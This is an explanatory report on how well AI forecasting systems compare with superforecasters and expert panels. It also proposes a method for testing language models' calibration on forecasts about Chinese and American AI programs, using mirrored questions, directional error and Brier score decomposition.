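The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, has several models make forecasts and uses another model to combine them.

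Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise two years earlier. The institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also says that about eight people typically forecast each question, under time pressure and without teams, while even its simplest paid jobs use at least 16. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but these are real weaknesses. A reader of the October update pointed out that the comparison also disadvantages the models, because it sets a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than one member.

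Some models also did well by copying market prices. When researchers included these prices in the prompt, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. A good score obtained by copying reveals almost nothing about what the model believes. *The copier line* argues that no forecaster on the leaderboard has clearly beaten the market price. The superforecasters scored 0.017 better than the price, but on only 57 resolved market questions.

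Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. The superforecasters' rescaled market score is 0.060 in the analysis, while Good Judgment's figure for April was 0.039. The superforecasters made no new forecasts in between, so the difference must come from newly resolved questions or changes in the adjustment.

### People against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus has a more direct comparison. Several times since 2024, a team of ten professional forecasters has answered the same questions as a team of the best bots, at about the same time. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

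100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

so zero is a tie and a negative number means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages.

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear win for people? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
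| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

In mid-2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. A year later the difference was well under 1 percent. Even so, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in summer 2026.

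People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, where most questions concern world events. Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that humans came first and second in the spring 2026 cup and an AI system came third. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) had argued that models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thought they were close. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he isn't neutral, but the leaderboard supports his view.

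These results mostly describe specialised systems that read the news before they answer. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which one system's Brier score (higher is worse) became 3.6 times as high without search. It also cites a study in which models' accuracy fell as their pretraining data aged, by about 21 percent over four years on true-or-false questions. Search reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. A system could therefore forecast China's next model release well because it found a news report, even if its underlying model had learned a stereotyped view of Chinese AI in pretraining. An analyst who used the same model without search would get answers that reflect the stereotype.

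### What an average can hide

Neither tournament has a separate score for questions about China. Metaculus included questions on geopolitics and AI in its spring tournament but grouped the results by answer type. The bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and slightly better on numeric questions. ForecastBench only separates scores for dataset questions from scores for market questions.

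A serious slant about one country would barely affect a system's overall score. Suppose five of the 99 yes-or-no questions in a tournament concern Chinese AI, and a system overstates the probability by 15 percentage points on each of those five but gives the right probability on the other 94. Its expected squared error rises by 0.15², or 0.0225, on each of the five and by about 0.001 on average over all 99. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 was 20 times that average increase. So a system can match the superforecasters' overall score and still make the error that reversed the advice in the joint-limit example.

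Policy analysts also ask conditional questions about government actions, such as whether Chinese labs will fall further behind if Washington tightens export controls. These tournaments rarely include such questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before his November 2026 article and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

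AI forecasters have a well-known tendency to underestimate progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, Alexander writes, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, during the year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. Bots' instructions could contribute to such errors. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for most questions about elections or treaties but risky for questions about AI, though nobody seems to have tested how much it affects forecasts.

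No comparable result shows whether AI forecasters systematically expect too much aggression or too much progress from China.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest regular survey of experts on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025 and plans to run for three years. It began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes roughly monthly surveys in which panelists give probabilities or ranges and explain their reasoning.

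One wave, in early 2026, covered security and geopolitics, so it is the natural place to look for expert forecasts of rival programs. The institute's summaries of its waves on AI research, timelines and major risks include no forecast of how far China will trail the United States. The major risks summary, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, does mention China as one of two countries among the ten largest economies that a democracy index classes as authoritarian. The median expert expected about the same number in 2040, but saw a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two more would join them if AI progress is rapid.

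In the same wave, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that, by 2030, a major government would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The question covered only the United States, Britain and the European Union, so the answers can't show whether experts think Beijing would be more or less willing than Washington to hold back a dangerous model. That comparison would have been valuable because forum users often claim that China will ignore safety.

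### Experts have expected too little

In late 2025 the institute asked LEAP panelists what the best model would score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that this meant five of 15 problems, so the score depends on very few answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 53 percent as the best score at the end of 2025.

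Todd, a member of the panel, checked many such forecasts, including his own. The table adds task-length figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026 | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd, who expected more than most panelists: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
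| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Median LEAP expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most LEAP panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Not every forecast was too low. Most panelists correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by this point. Leaders of AI companies, whom many people accuse of hype, were only a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

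Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI progress sped up after 2024, and he assumed it might return to the older, slower trend. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a model improves at a constant rate, its score may go from 2 to 4 percent and later from 10 to 20, but a forecaster who thinks in percentage points would expect 10 to become 12. Both mistakes would affect many forecasts in the same direction, so the five rows of the table aren't independent failures. Forecasters may have missed the speed-up and then got everything that depended on it wrong.

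Expert knowledge helped somewhat. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did. But the difference isn't consistent. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, based on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The questions covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI.

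An expert who underestimates AI progress in every country will give too low a probability that a Chinese model reaches a certain score by December, but could still be right about how many months Chinese models trail American ones, because the error affects both sides. A language model's low forecast for a Chinese lab may likewise reflect general caution about AI rather than an opinion of China. Distinguishing the two requires asking the model a similar question about an American lab.

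### A prediction about predictions

For one of its first results, which was widely noticed, LEAP asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. In that scenario, AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at a very wide range of tasks. The institute wrongly reported that experts gave the scenario a 23 percent chance.

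The expected share of panelists who will call progress rapid is different from the probability that most of them will. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress so obvious that every panelist will agree, and that otherwise none will. Another is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid. Both would answer 23 percent when asked for the expected share, but the first thinks there is a 23 percent chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid, and the second thinks there is no chance.

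Readers raised the problem in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report and the post. The pseudonymous writer titotal later published a full explanation of the error. A later LEAP question avoids the ambiguity by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the probability at 80 percent.

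A question about a government's aims could use the same form. For instance, it could ask whether most of a panel will agree in 2028 that Beijing has started a crash program to build AGI. The question would then have a definite answer, but a model that predicted it correctly might only have predicted the panelists' prejudices.

### Forecasts of the rivalry itself

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which works with parts of the US government, has a topic on which countries will lead in AI research, microelectronics, software and talent, but its individual questions can be much narrower. In a 2024 list of its questions, the crowd gave a 5 percent chance that Microsoft would announce by the end of the year that it was closing or moving its AI research lab in China. In a list from December 2025, with two weeks of the year left, the crowd gave a 9 percent chance of new or expanded American export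 controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights that year. Such questions are easy to settle, but these two concern decisions by an American company and the American government, so an analyst learns little from them about what Beijing will do.

CSET's Foretell, an older project, tried to connect narrow questions to the large ones. It had about 1,000 forecasters in October 2020, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). CSET wrote three scenarios for the AI industry and US-China tensions, then chose measurable signs of each, such as the volume of trade between the two countries and the size of the Pentagon's AI grants. It compared the crowd's forecasts with a projection of past data to see where people expected a break with the trend. Early results in CSET's *Future Indices* pointed to rising tension and more Pentagon spending on AI research. This comparison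 would also help in studying stereotypes, since it shows whether a forecaster expects China to change course or simply continue what it has been doing.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will stay three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Recorded Future estimated the same lag in 2025 and judged that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by its target date. Whether these estimates are too generous to China or too harsh can depend on who measures the lag. They would be slightly too generous by Epoch AI's average of seven months and CAISI's figure of eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but slightly too harsh by DeepSeek's own results, which put its model only two months behind.

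In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46 percent expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI, while 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Like LEAP's 23 percent, the 46 percent is a share of respondents, not a probability. The experts thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, though Brandt and Segal call the prospect dim. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that the respondents had little confidence in predictions so far ahead.

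### Do Chinese experts take part?

There is little public evidence that these panels include Chinese experts. LEAP's summaries compare experts, superforecasters and the public, but don't group panelists by country. Metaculus is open to anyone online, so some of its forecasters may well live in China. The RAND Forecasting Initiative does work for the US government, which could discourage Chinese researchers from joining and get those who did into trouble at home.

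Chinese institutions collect expert opinion separately. A report from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, combines the judgements of dozens of senior specialists and identifies ten main risks. It rates technological decoupling as high-probability and a partial bursting of the AI bubble as unlikely but high-impact. These labels can't be used to calculate a Brier score, because "high-probability" could mean 60 percent to one reader and 90 to another. A panel in Washington would also probably ask about risks that China creates, rather than the risks to China that this report covers.

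An expert panel is a limited check on a model because American experts and American language models have learned from much of the same English writing about China, including the same newspapers and some of the same forums. If both give a 40 percent chance that Beijing will nationalise its leading AI lab, the agreement may only reflect their shared reading. The outcomes of many such questions would eventually show whether these estimates were too high. But no outcome will settle what Beijing's motives are, so on that subject a panel without Chinese experts could make a shared prejudice look like an expert consensus.

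## How could a model's calibration on rival AI programs be tested?

A test that compares models only with experts can't detect a prejudice that both share, so it should also compare their forecasts with what actually happens. Nobody seems to have run such a test on rival AI programs, but the methods exist. Researchers would write roughly 100 questions about the coming year, collect forecasts from models and from experts in several countries on the same day, and score them once the outcomes are known.

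### Questions that anyone can settle

A forecasting question needs a deadline, a named source and a rule for doubtful cases. "Will China catch up with the United States in AI?" has none of these, and the answer depends on whose figures count. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) covered a Stanford report on the narrowing gap. According to Futurism, the report put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 and found that American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025. But Epoch AI's index had an American model in first place throughout 2025, so the same forecast could be right by one ranking and wrong by the other.

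Here are six example questions for a test that begins in January 2027. The deadline is 31 December 2027 for all but the two capability questions. The last column describes how a yes would look to an American worried about China's program.

| Area | Question | Source | A yes is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does a Chinese model have the top score among models released before 1 July 2027? | Epoch Capabilities Index on 1 August 2027 | Alarming |
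| Capability | Do all Chinese models released before 1 July 2027 score lower than the best American model released before 1 December 2026? | Epoch Capabilities Index on 1 August 2027 | Reassuring |
| Compute | Has Epoch AI credited one data centre in China with the capacity of at least 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips? | Epoch AI's reports | Alarming |
| Regulation | Has a national authority in China publicly ordered a company to delay, restrict or withdraw a model because of dangerous capabilities? | Official notice, or else Xinhua or Reuters | Reassuring |
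| Incidents | Has the US Justice Department charged anyone with stealing an American company's model weights for a Chinese company or agency? | Justice Department announcements | Alarming |
| Agreements | Have both governments published the same written commitment on AI? | Websites of the White House and China's foreign ministry | Reassuring |

The detailed rules should settle likely disputes in advance. For example, two models' margins of error on Epoch AI's index can overlap, so the model with the higher central estimate should count as ahead. The compute threshold is about five times the capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger. Researchers could write more questions of this kind using the public database of AI chip imports that Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

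The regulation question is a China-specific version of one the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists, about whether a major government would restrict an AI model's release. Its rules must exclude restrictions over political content, or a ban on a chatbot for its answers about Taiwan would count as a safety measure. The incident question depends on American prosecutors bringing charges as well as on Chinese spying, so a model could predict a great deal of theft and still reasonably put the chance of charges at 5 percent.

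Even carefully screened questions sometimes have to be annulled. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI agents drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. An expert forecaster then checked a random 100 and annulled three, two of them because the permitted sources never published the necessary data. A backup source for each question would reduce that risk. The researchers also estimated that their automatic system settled about 5 percent of questions incorrectly. Settling a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so people could settle all 100 in about 22 hours.

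Only 29 percent of those 1,499 questions resolved to yes, so a model biased toward yes will overestimate the probability of most events. If every question described an alarming outcome, this bias would look like hostility to China. Half of the questions should therefore describe reassuring outcomes, where the same bias would look like too much trust. These questions should concern separate events, because negating an alarming question doesn't add a new outcome.

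### Mirrored questions

Even on a balanced list, a generally pessimistic model could overestimate the likelihood of alarming events in China and underestimate that of reassuring ones without holding a hostile view of China. *OptimismBench* (2026) measured whether 16 models favoured good or bad outcomes in pairs of inverted questions. Fourteen leaned towards good outcomes, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet leaned towards bad ones by 5.1 and 7.7 points.

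Mirrored questions help because they differ only in which country they name. The mirrored regulation question is about a federal authority in the United States. The mirrored theft question is about China's Ministry of State Security announcing a case in which someone stole a Chinese company's weights for an American company or agency. These versions can also be used to test Chinese models for exaggerated beliefs about American intentions. The question about an agreement has no mirrored version because it already names both countries.

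The correct answers to a mirrored pair of questions aren't always equal. In November 2026 the largest American data centre already had the capacity of more than a million H100s, so the correct answer to the American version of the compute question is close to 100 percent. A model that gave China the same probability would be badly wrong. For this reason, Choi and colleagues compare each country with its own baseline. Researchers could instead ask whether each country will build a site five times as large as its current largest, but fivefold growth is much harder for the country that starts with a million chips.

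A better method is to compare the errors:

country tilt = average (forecast − outcome) for China − average (forecast − outcome) for the United States

Suppose a model's forecasts average 40 percent for China and 25 percent for the United States, and 35 and 20 percent of the events happen. Both errors are +5 points, so the tilt, which is the difference between them, is zero even though the forecasts differ. If the model had averaged 30 percent for both countries, its errors would have been −5 and +10, and its forecasts for China would have been 15 points too low relative to those for the United States.

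### Why past events won't do

Researchers could get results immediately by asking about events from 2025 or 2026. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why such tests can go wrong. One problem is that the selection of questions can give away answers. For example, in 2021 people could sensibly ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. If a model gets this question in 2025 as part of a set with known answers, it can deduce that the answer is no, because she could not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set and 10 percent in another had flaws of this sort.

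Search results also reflect later knowledge, even when limited to older pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous in the pandemic. A search for "DeepSeek" limited to 2023 might likewise favour pages that became important only after the company's success.

Published knowledge cutoffs aren't reliable either. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no record of Joe Biden meeting Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of their meeting, 15 November. This might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit. But a researcher who relied on the official date would not have known there was a problem.

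The usual check for leaked outcomes is whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check is uninformative. They took ForecastBench questions that had all resolved after the cutoffs of five leading models and split them into an earlier and a later half. None of the models could have memorised the outcomes, but four did clearly better on the earlier half because models have more information about the period close to their cutoff.

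Zhang and Stadie also calculated how much a partial leak can improve a score. If a model's honest forecast is *h*, the outcome is *o*, and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome, then

squared error with the leak = (1 − w)² × (h − o)²

A vague memory of a news story about Chinese chips could make a biased model look well calibrated. If the model would have given an event a 30 percent chance without any knowledge of the outcome, and the event happened, its squared error would be 0.49. If the leaked memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 65 percent, the error falls to 0.12. That reduction is three quarters of what the model would gain from knowing the outcome.

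Researchers who can't wait for future events can compare the model with an older one from the same family whose training data predates the outcomes. Or they can follow *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which used a conflict that began after every tested model's training had ended. Future events are still the safest choice, and a year's wait is reasonable because policy analysts could use the evidence for longer than that.

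### Collecting the forecasts

Models and experts should answer on the same day with the same information, since one chip announcement could change many forecasts overnight. Bosse and colleagues' procedure makes this possible. Their agents gathered evidence from the web, and the forecasting models then used it to give a probability without searching again. Researchers could collect one set of English and Chinese documents per question the same way and translate each document into the other language. They should leave out prediction market prices, because models can copy them.

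The test would run each model family under eight conditions, combining base or chat model, English or Chinese, and forecasts with or without the documents. Base models can't run searches, so they would be given a text that contains the documents and ends with "Probability:", which they would continue. Chat models could also run once with live search, to show what an analyst would get. Few companies release base models of their leading systems, so much of this comparison would have to use open models.

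Base and chat versions of a model may differ in calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that ordinary pretraining should produce good calibration under certain conditions and that reinforcement learning in post-training can break it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. But the theoretical argument concerns questions that resemble the training data, so a base model that is well calibrated on an exam could still be badly calibrated on Chinese regulation in 2027.

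Every question should appear in several wordings, particularly for chat models. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than the base version. With 100 questions, five wordings, five repetitions and eight model versions, each model family would give 20,000 answers, not counting the mirrored questions. The repetitions make the forecasts more precise, but there are still only 100 outcomes to compare them with.

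Testing in a third language would also be useful, because a difference between English and Chinese answers needn't come from Chinese state media or English forums. Bladon and Bent found that all four Chinese chat models they tested were less favourable to China in French than in English, and that Baichuan was also slightly less favourable in Chinese than in English.

The expert panel could have 30 Americans, 30 Chinese and 30 people from other countries, such as India, Singapore and Britain. At five minutes a question, 100 questions would take more than eight hours, so each expert should answer a random third of them. That would give about ten forecasts per question from each group. A university in a third country could run the panel and publish only group averages, which might make Chinese researchers more willing to join.

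Experts would forecast before and after reading the documents, to match the two versions of each model. They should make their first forecast without using a chatbot, or the comparison may measure the models' influence on the experts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a way to look for such influence by comparing the models' pattern of errors across five topics, including technology and geopolitics, with the pattern among human forecasters before and after ChatGPT came out.

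### Directional error

On questions that all point the same way, the simplest measure of a slant is

directional error = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)

Overall bias equals the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. A positive result on alarming questions means the forecaster expected too much trouble. Statisticians call this bias calibration in the large, a term that *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) uses for one component of the Brier score.

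With *A* for the directional error on alarming questions and *R* for the error on reassuring ones, researchers can separate a habit of saying yes from a tendency to expect the worst:

habit of saying yes = (A + R) / 2

alarm = (A − R) / 2

If a model's errors are +14 points on alarming questions and +10 on reassuring ones, the habit of saying yes accounts for 12 points and alarm for 2. If the errors are +14 and −10, alarm accounts for 12 points and the habit of saying yes for 2.

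Suppose the test includes 50 alarming outcomes, of which 10, or 20 percent, happen. The model's forecasts average 34 percent and the experts' average 22 percent, so the model's directional error is +14 points and the experts' is +2.

Some of that could be luck, because a few more events might easily have happened. If the questions are independent, the standard error is roughly

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.057

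or about 6 points. Two standard errors on either side of +14 give a range from about +3 to +25, so the model was probably too alarmed. The experts' error of +2 is well within what chance would produce.

But the questions are not independent. If Washington tightens its chip controls, this could affect China's computing power, its models' scores and the prospects for an agreement. Suppose that the 50 questions fall into five groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.26 between outcomes in the same group. They then carry about as much information as

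50 / (1 + 9 × 0.26) ≈ 15

independent questions. The standard error rises to √(0.2 × 0.8 / 15), or about 10 points, and the range runs from about −7 to +35. The same +14 is no longer good evidence of a slant.

Adding questions in the same five groups would help very little. With that correlation, even thousands of them would provide only as much information as about 19 independent questions. A standard error of 7 points, half the model's error, requires 33. Adding unrelated subjects or repeating the test in later years would help more. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing over several separate periods, because a forecaster whose forecasts all depend on one assumption, such as the result of an election, can come first in a single period by luck.

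The 12-point difference between the model and the experts doesn't depend on these outcomes. Both answered the same questions, so the outcomes cancel when one error is subtracted from the other. Researchers would know on the first day that the model's forecasts were more alarming than the experts', but they would have to wait for the outcomes to learn which forecasts were more accurate.

### Calibration curve and Brier score

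A directional error of zero can hide large errors in opposite directions. To find these, researchers sort the forecasts into groups by size. If group *k* contains n_k forecasts with an average of p_k, the share of its events that happened is

q_k = (1/n_k) × Σ outcomes in group k

A calibration curve plots q_k against p_k. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below it mean the forecasts were too high.

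The groups also allow researchers to split the Brier score. When every forecast in a group is the same, the group's average squared error is

q_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − q_k)p_k² = (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k)

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the full split from this step. With w_k for the share of all forecasts in group *k* and q for the overall share of events that happened,

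Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − q)² + q(1 − q)

The three terms are calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution lowers the score, and it is high when events happen at very different rates across the forecaster's groups. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

To continue the example, suppose for simplicity that the model and the experts each used only two probabilities.

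| Forecaster | Forecast | Questions | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20% | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| Model | 55% | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| Experts | 10% | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Experts | 70% | 10 | 6 (60%) |

These figures match the averages of 34 and 22 percent and give the following scores.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
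| Experts | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.122 |

Someone who answered 20 percent to every question would have scored 0.160 and beaten the model. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that a useful forecast needs more resolution than calibration error. The model picked out the likelier events to some extent, and lowering all its forecasts by 14 percentage points would have cut its calibration error to about 0.002. The experts would still have scored better, because they were much better at telling which events would happen.

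The less useful of two forecasts can be the better calibrated one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10 percent to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5 percent to each of the others. The second forecast is more useful but has worse calibration.

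With 50 questions, the curve is unreliable. In the model's upper group, 7 of 20 events happened, and the standard error of that rate is about 11 percentage points even if the questions are independent. The result can also depend on how the forecasts are grouped. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses the CORP method, which avoids having to choose groups by fitting a curve that never falls as the forecast rises.

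The Brier score also improves little with better forecasts of rare events, which include many of the most alarming ones in this subject. If an event has a 5 percent chance, a forecaster who says so has an expected squared error of 0.0475, so even perfect foresight would reduce the error by only that amount. A moderate improvement on questions with near-even odds can reduce it by twice as much. Paleka and colleagues recommend also reporting the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes about rare events more heavily.

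### Intentions

No announcement will settle whether Beijing wants to dominate the world through AI, so this belief needs indirect tests. One is to ask about observable events that the supposed aim makes more likely. Suppose that a model puts the chance that Beijing has started a crash program to build AGI at 60 percent. Asked whether a state project will control most of China's AI chips by the end of 2028, it says 70 percent if there is such a program and 10 percent if there isn't. Its overall probability for that event should then be

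0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

If the model gives the event only a 15 percent chance when asked directly, its answers conflict, because that forecast would fit a belief in the crash program of about 8 percent rather than 60. The model may be repeating the race narrative when asked about motives without using it to predict what Beijing will do.

The forecast about the chips will eventually be scored, unlike the belief in the program. But the link between them is a matter of opinion. A government might centralise its chips because it has too few, or run a program that no outsider detects. Experts should therefore give their own estimates of the two conditional probabilities, so that a dispute about evidence isn't mistaken for one about motives.

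Consistency checks can test a model's forecasts even when the outcomes are unknown. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100 percent, and paraphrases of a question should get the same answer. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the paraphrase check more than half the time. A failure was an inconsistency about as serious as giving an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite 60 percent.

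Some checks tracked accuracy well. Violations of the rule that P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the less consistent models were, if anything, more accurate. The check in the chip example also tracked accuracy poorly by this measure, with correlations of 0.20 and −0.11.

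Consistency checks can show that a model has no stable belief about Beijing's aims, but not that a stable belief is correct. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent passes several of the checks, and a prejudiced model could pass every one if all its answers followed from the same prejudice. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve.

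A third method is to predict what experts will conclude. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, split forecasters with good records into separate groups and rewarded each person for predicting the other group's median. In an experiment with questions that had verifiable answers, forecasters under this kind of incentive were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes, and both did better than a group with no reward for accuracy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this experiment differed from reciprocal scoring proper, so the result may not carry over fully. Tetlock (2022) recommends such scores as a supplement to scores based on outcomes.

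In the test of Beijing's aims, models and experts would predict the median answer of a panel that meets in 2028. The danger is that they all predict the panel's prejudices. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who expects the others to be biased has a reason not to report an honest belief. They also discuss a forecaster who has read an untranslated article but ignores it because the other group won't know about it. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. But if only five members of a panel read Chinese, the chance that all five miss it is 59 percent.

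People may also be good at predicting others just because they hold common views. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament on existential risk in which forecasters also predicted one another's answers. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, compared with 7 percent for the fifth who did it worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The paper suggests that the better predictors understood their opponents' arguments better, but people with unusual views may find the majority harder to predict.

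Using separate American, Chinese and third-country panels would limit the problem. A model that accurately predicts all three panels' answers has learned what each group believes, and researchers could compare its own answers with theirs. If its answers always match the American panel's, even on questions where the Chinese panel has cited documents that the Americans missed, they probably depend more on whose writing it was trained on than on the evidence.

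### Reading the results

If a model agrees with American experts but not with events, both may have learned the same mistaken account from the same newspapers and forums. A single surprise, such as a sudden agreement between Washington and Beijing, could produce the same pattern. To help tell these apart, researchers could check whether Chinese and third-country experts made the same error. Shared reading is the more likely explanation if only the Americans made it, but if all three groups did, the year was probably just hard to predict.

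If the model's forecasts match events but differ from the experts' forecasts, the experts may be the ones relying on a stereotype, and an analyst would have reason to trust the model more. But the model might also have found market prices through live search, or been lucky. Researchers could measure how much search helped by having the model forecast without documents, and how much was luck by testing it on another year's questions.

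The case for correction is clearest when a model matches neither, as in the invented example. The experts scored better, which shows that people could have made more accurate forecasts with the same documents. If the model's errors are much larger on the questions about China than on the mirrored questions about the United States, and they remain after it has read the documents, the belief behind them fits the definition of a stereotype. If the errors are similar for both countries, the model has a general problem with forecasting AI.

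### Other causes of miscalibration

Finding a clear stereotype in a model's answers wouldn't show that forum speculation caused it. Newspapers, think tanks and officials make the same claims, and a base model trained on all of them would give the same answer whichever source influenced it most. Post-training could also be responsible. *OptimismBench* found that post-training reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models and increased optimism in all four pairs of Llama models.

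Models can also be badly calibrated because they know little about a country or rely on a crude rule. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted escalation every time in the most neglected conflict zones. GPT-4o never predicted it in 120 cases from four heavily covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), so it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model given eleven numbers about recent events and no country names caught all five. The same patterns in forecasts about Chinese AI would make Llama look alarmist and GPT-4o complacent, but forum text isn't needed to produce either.

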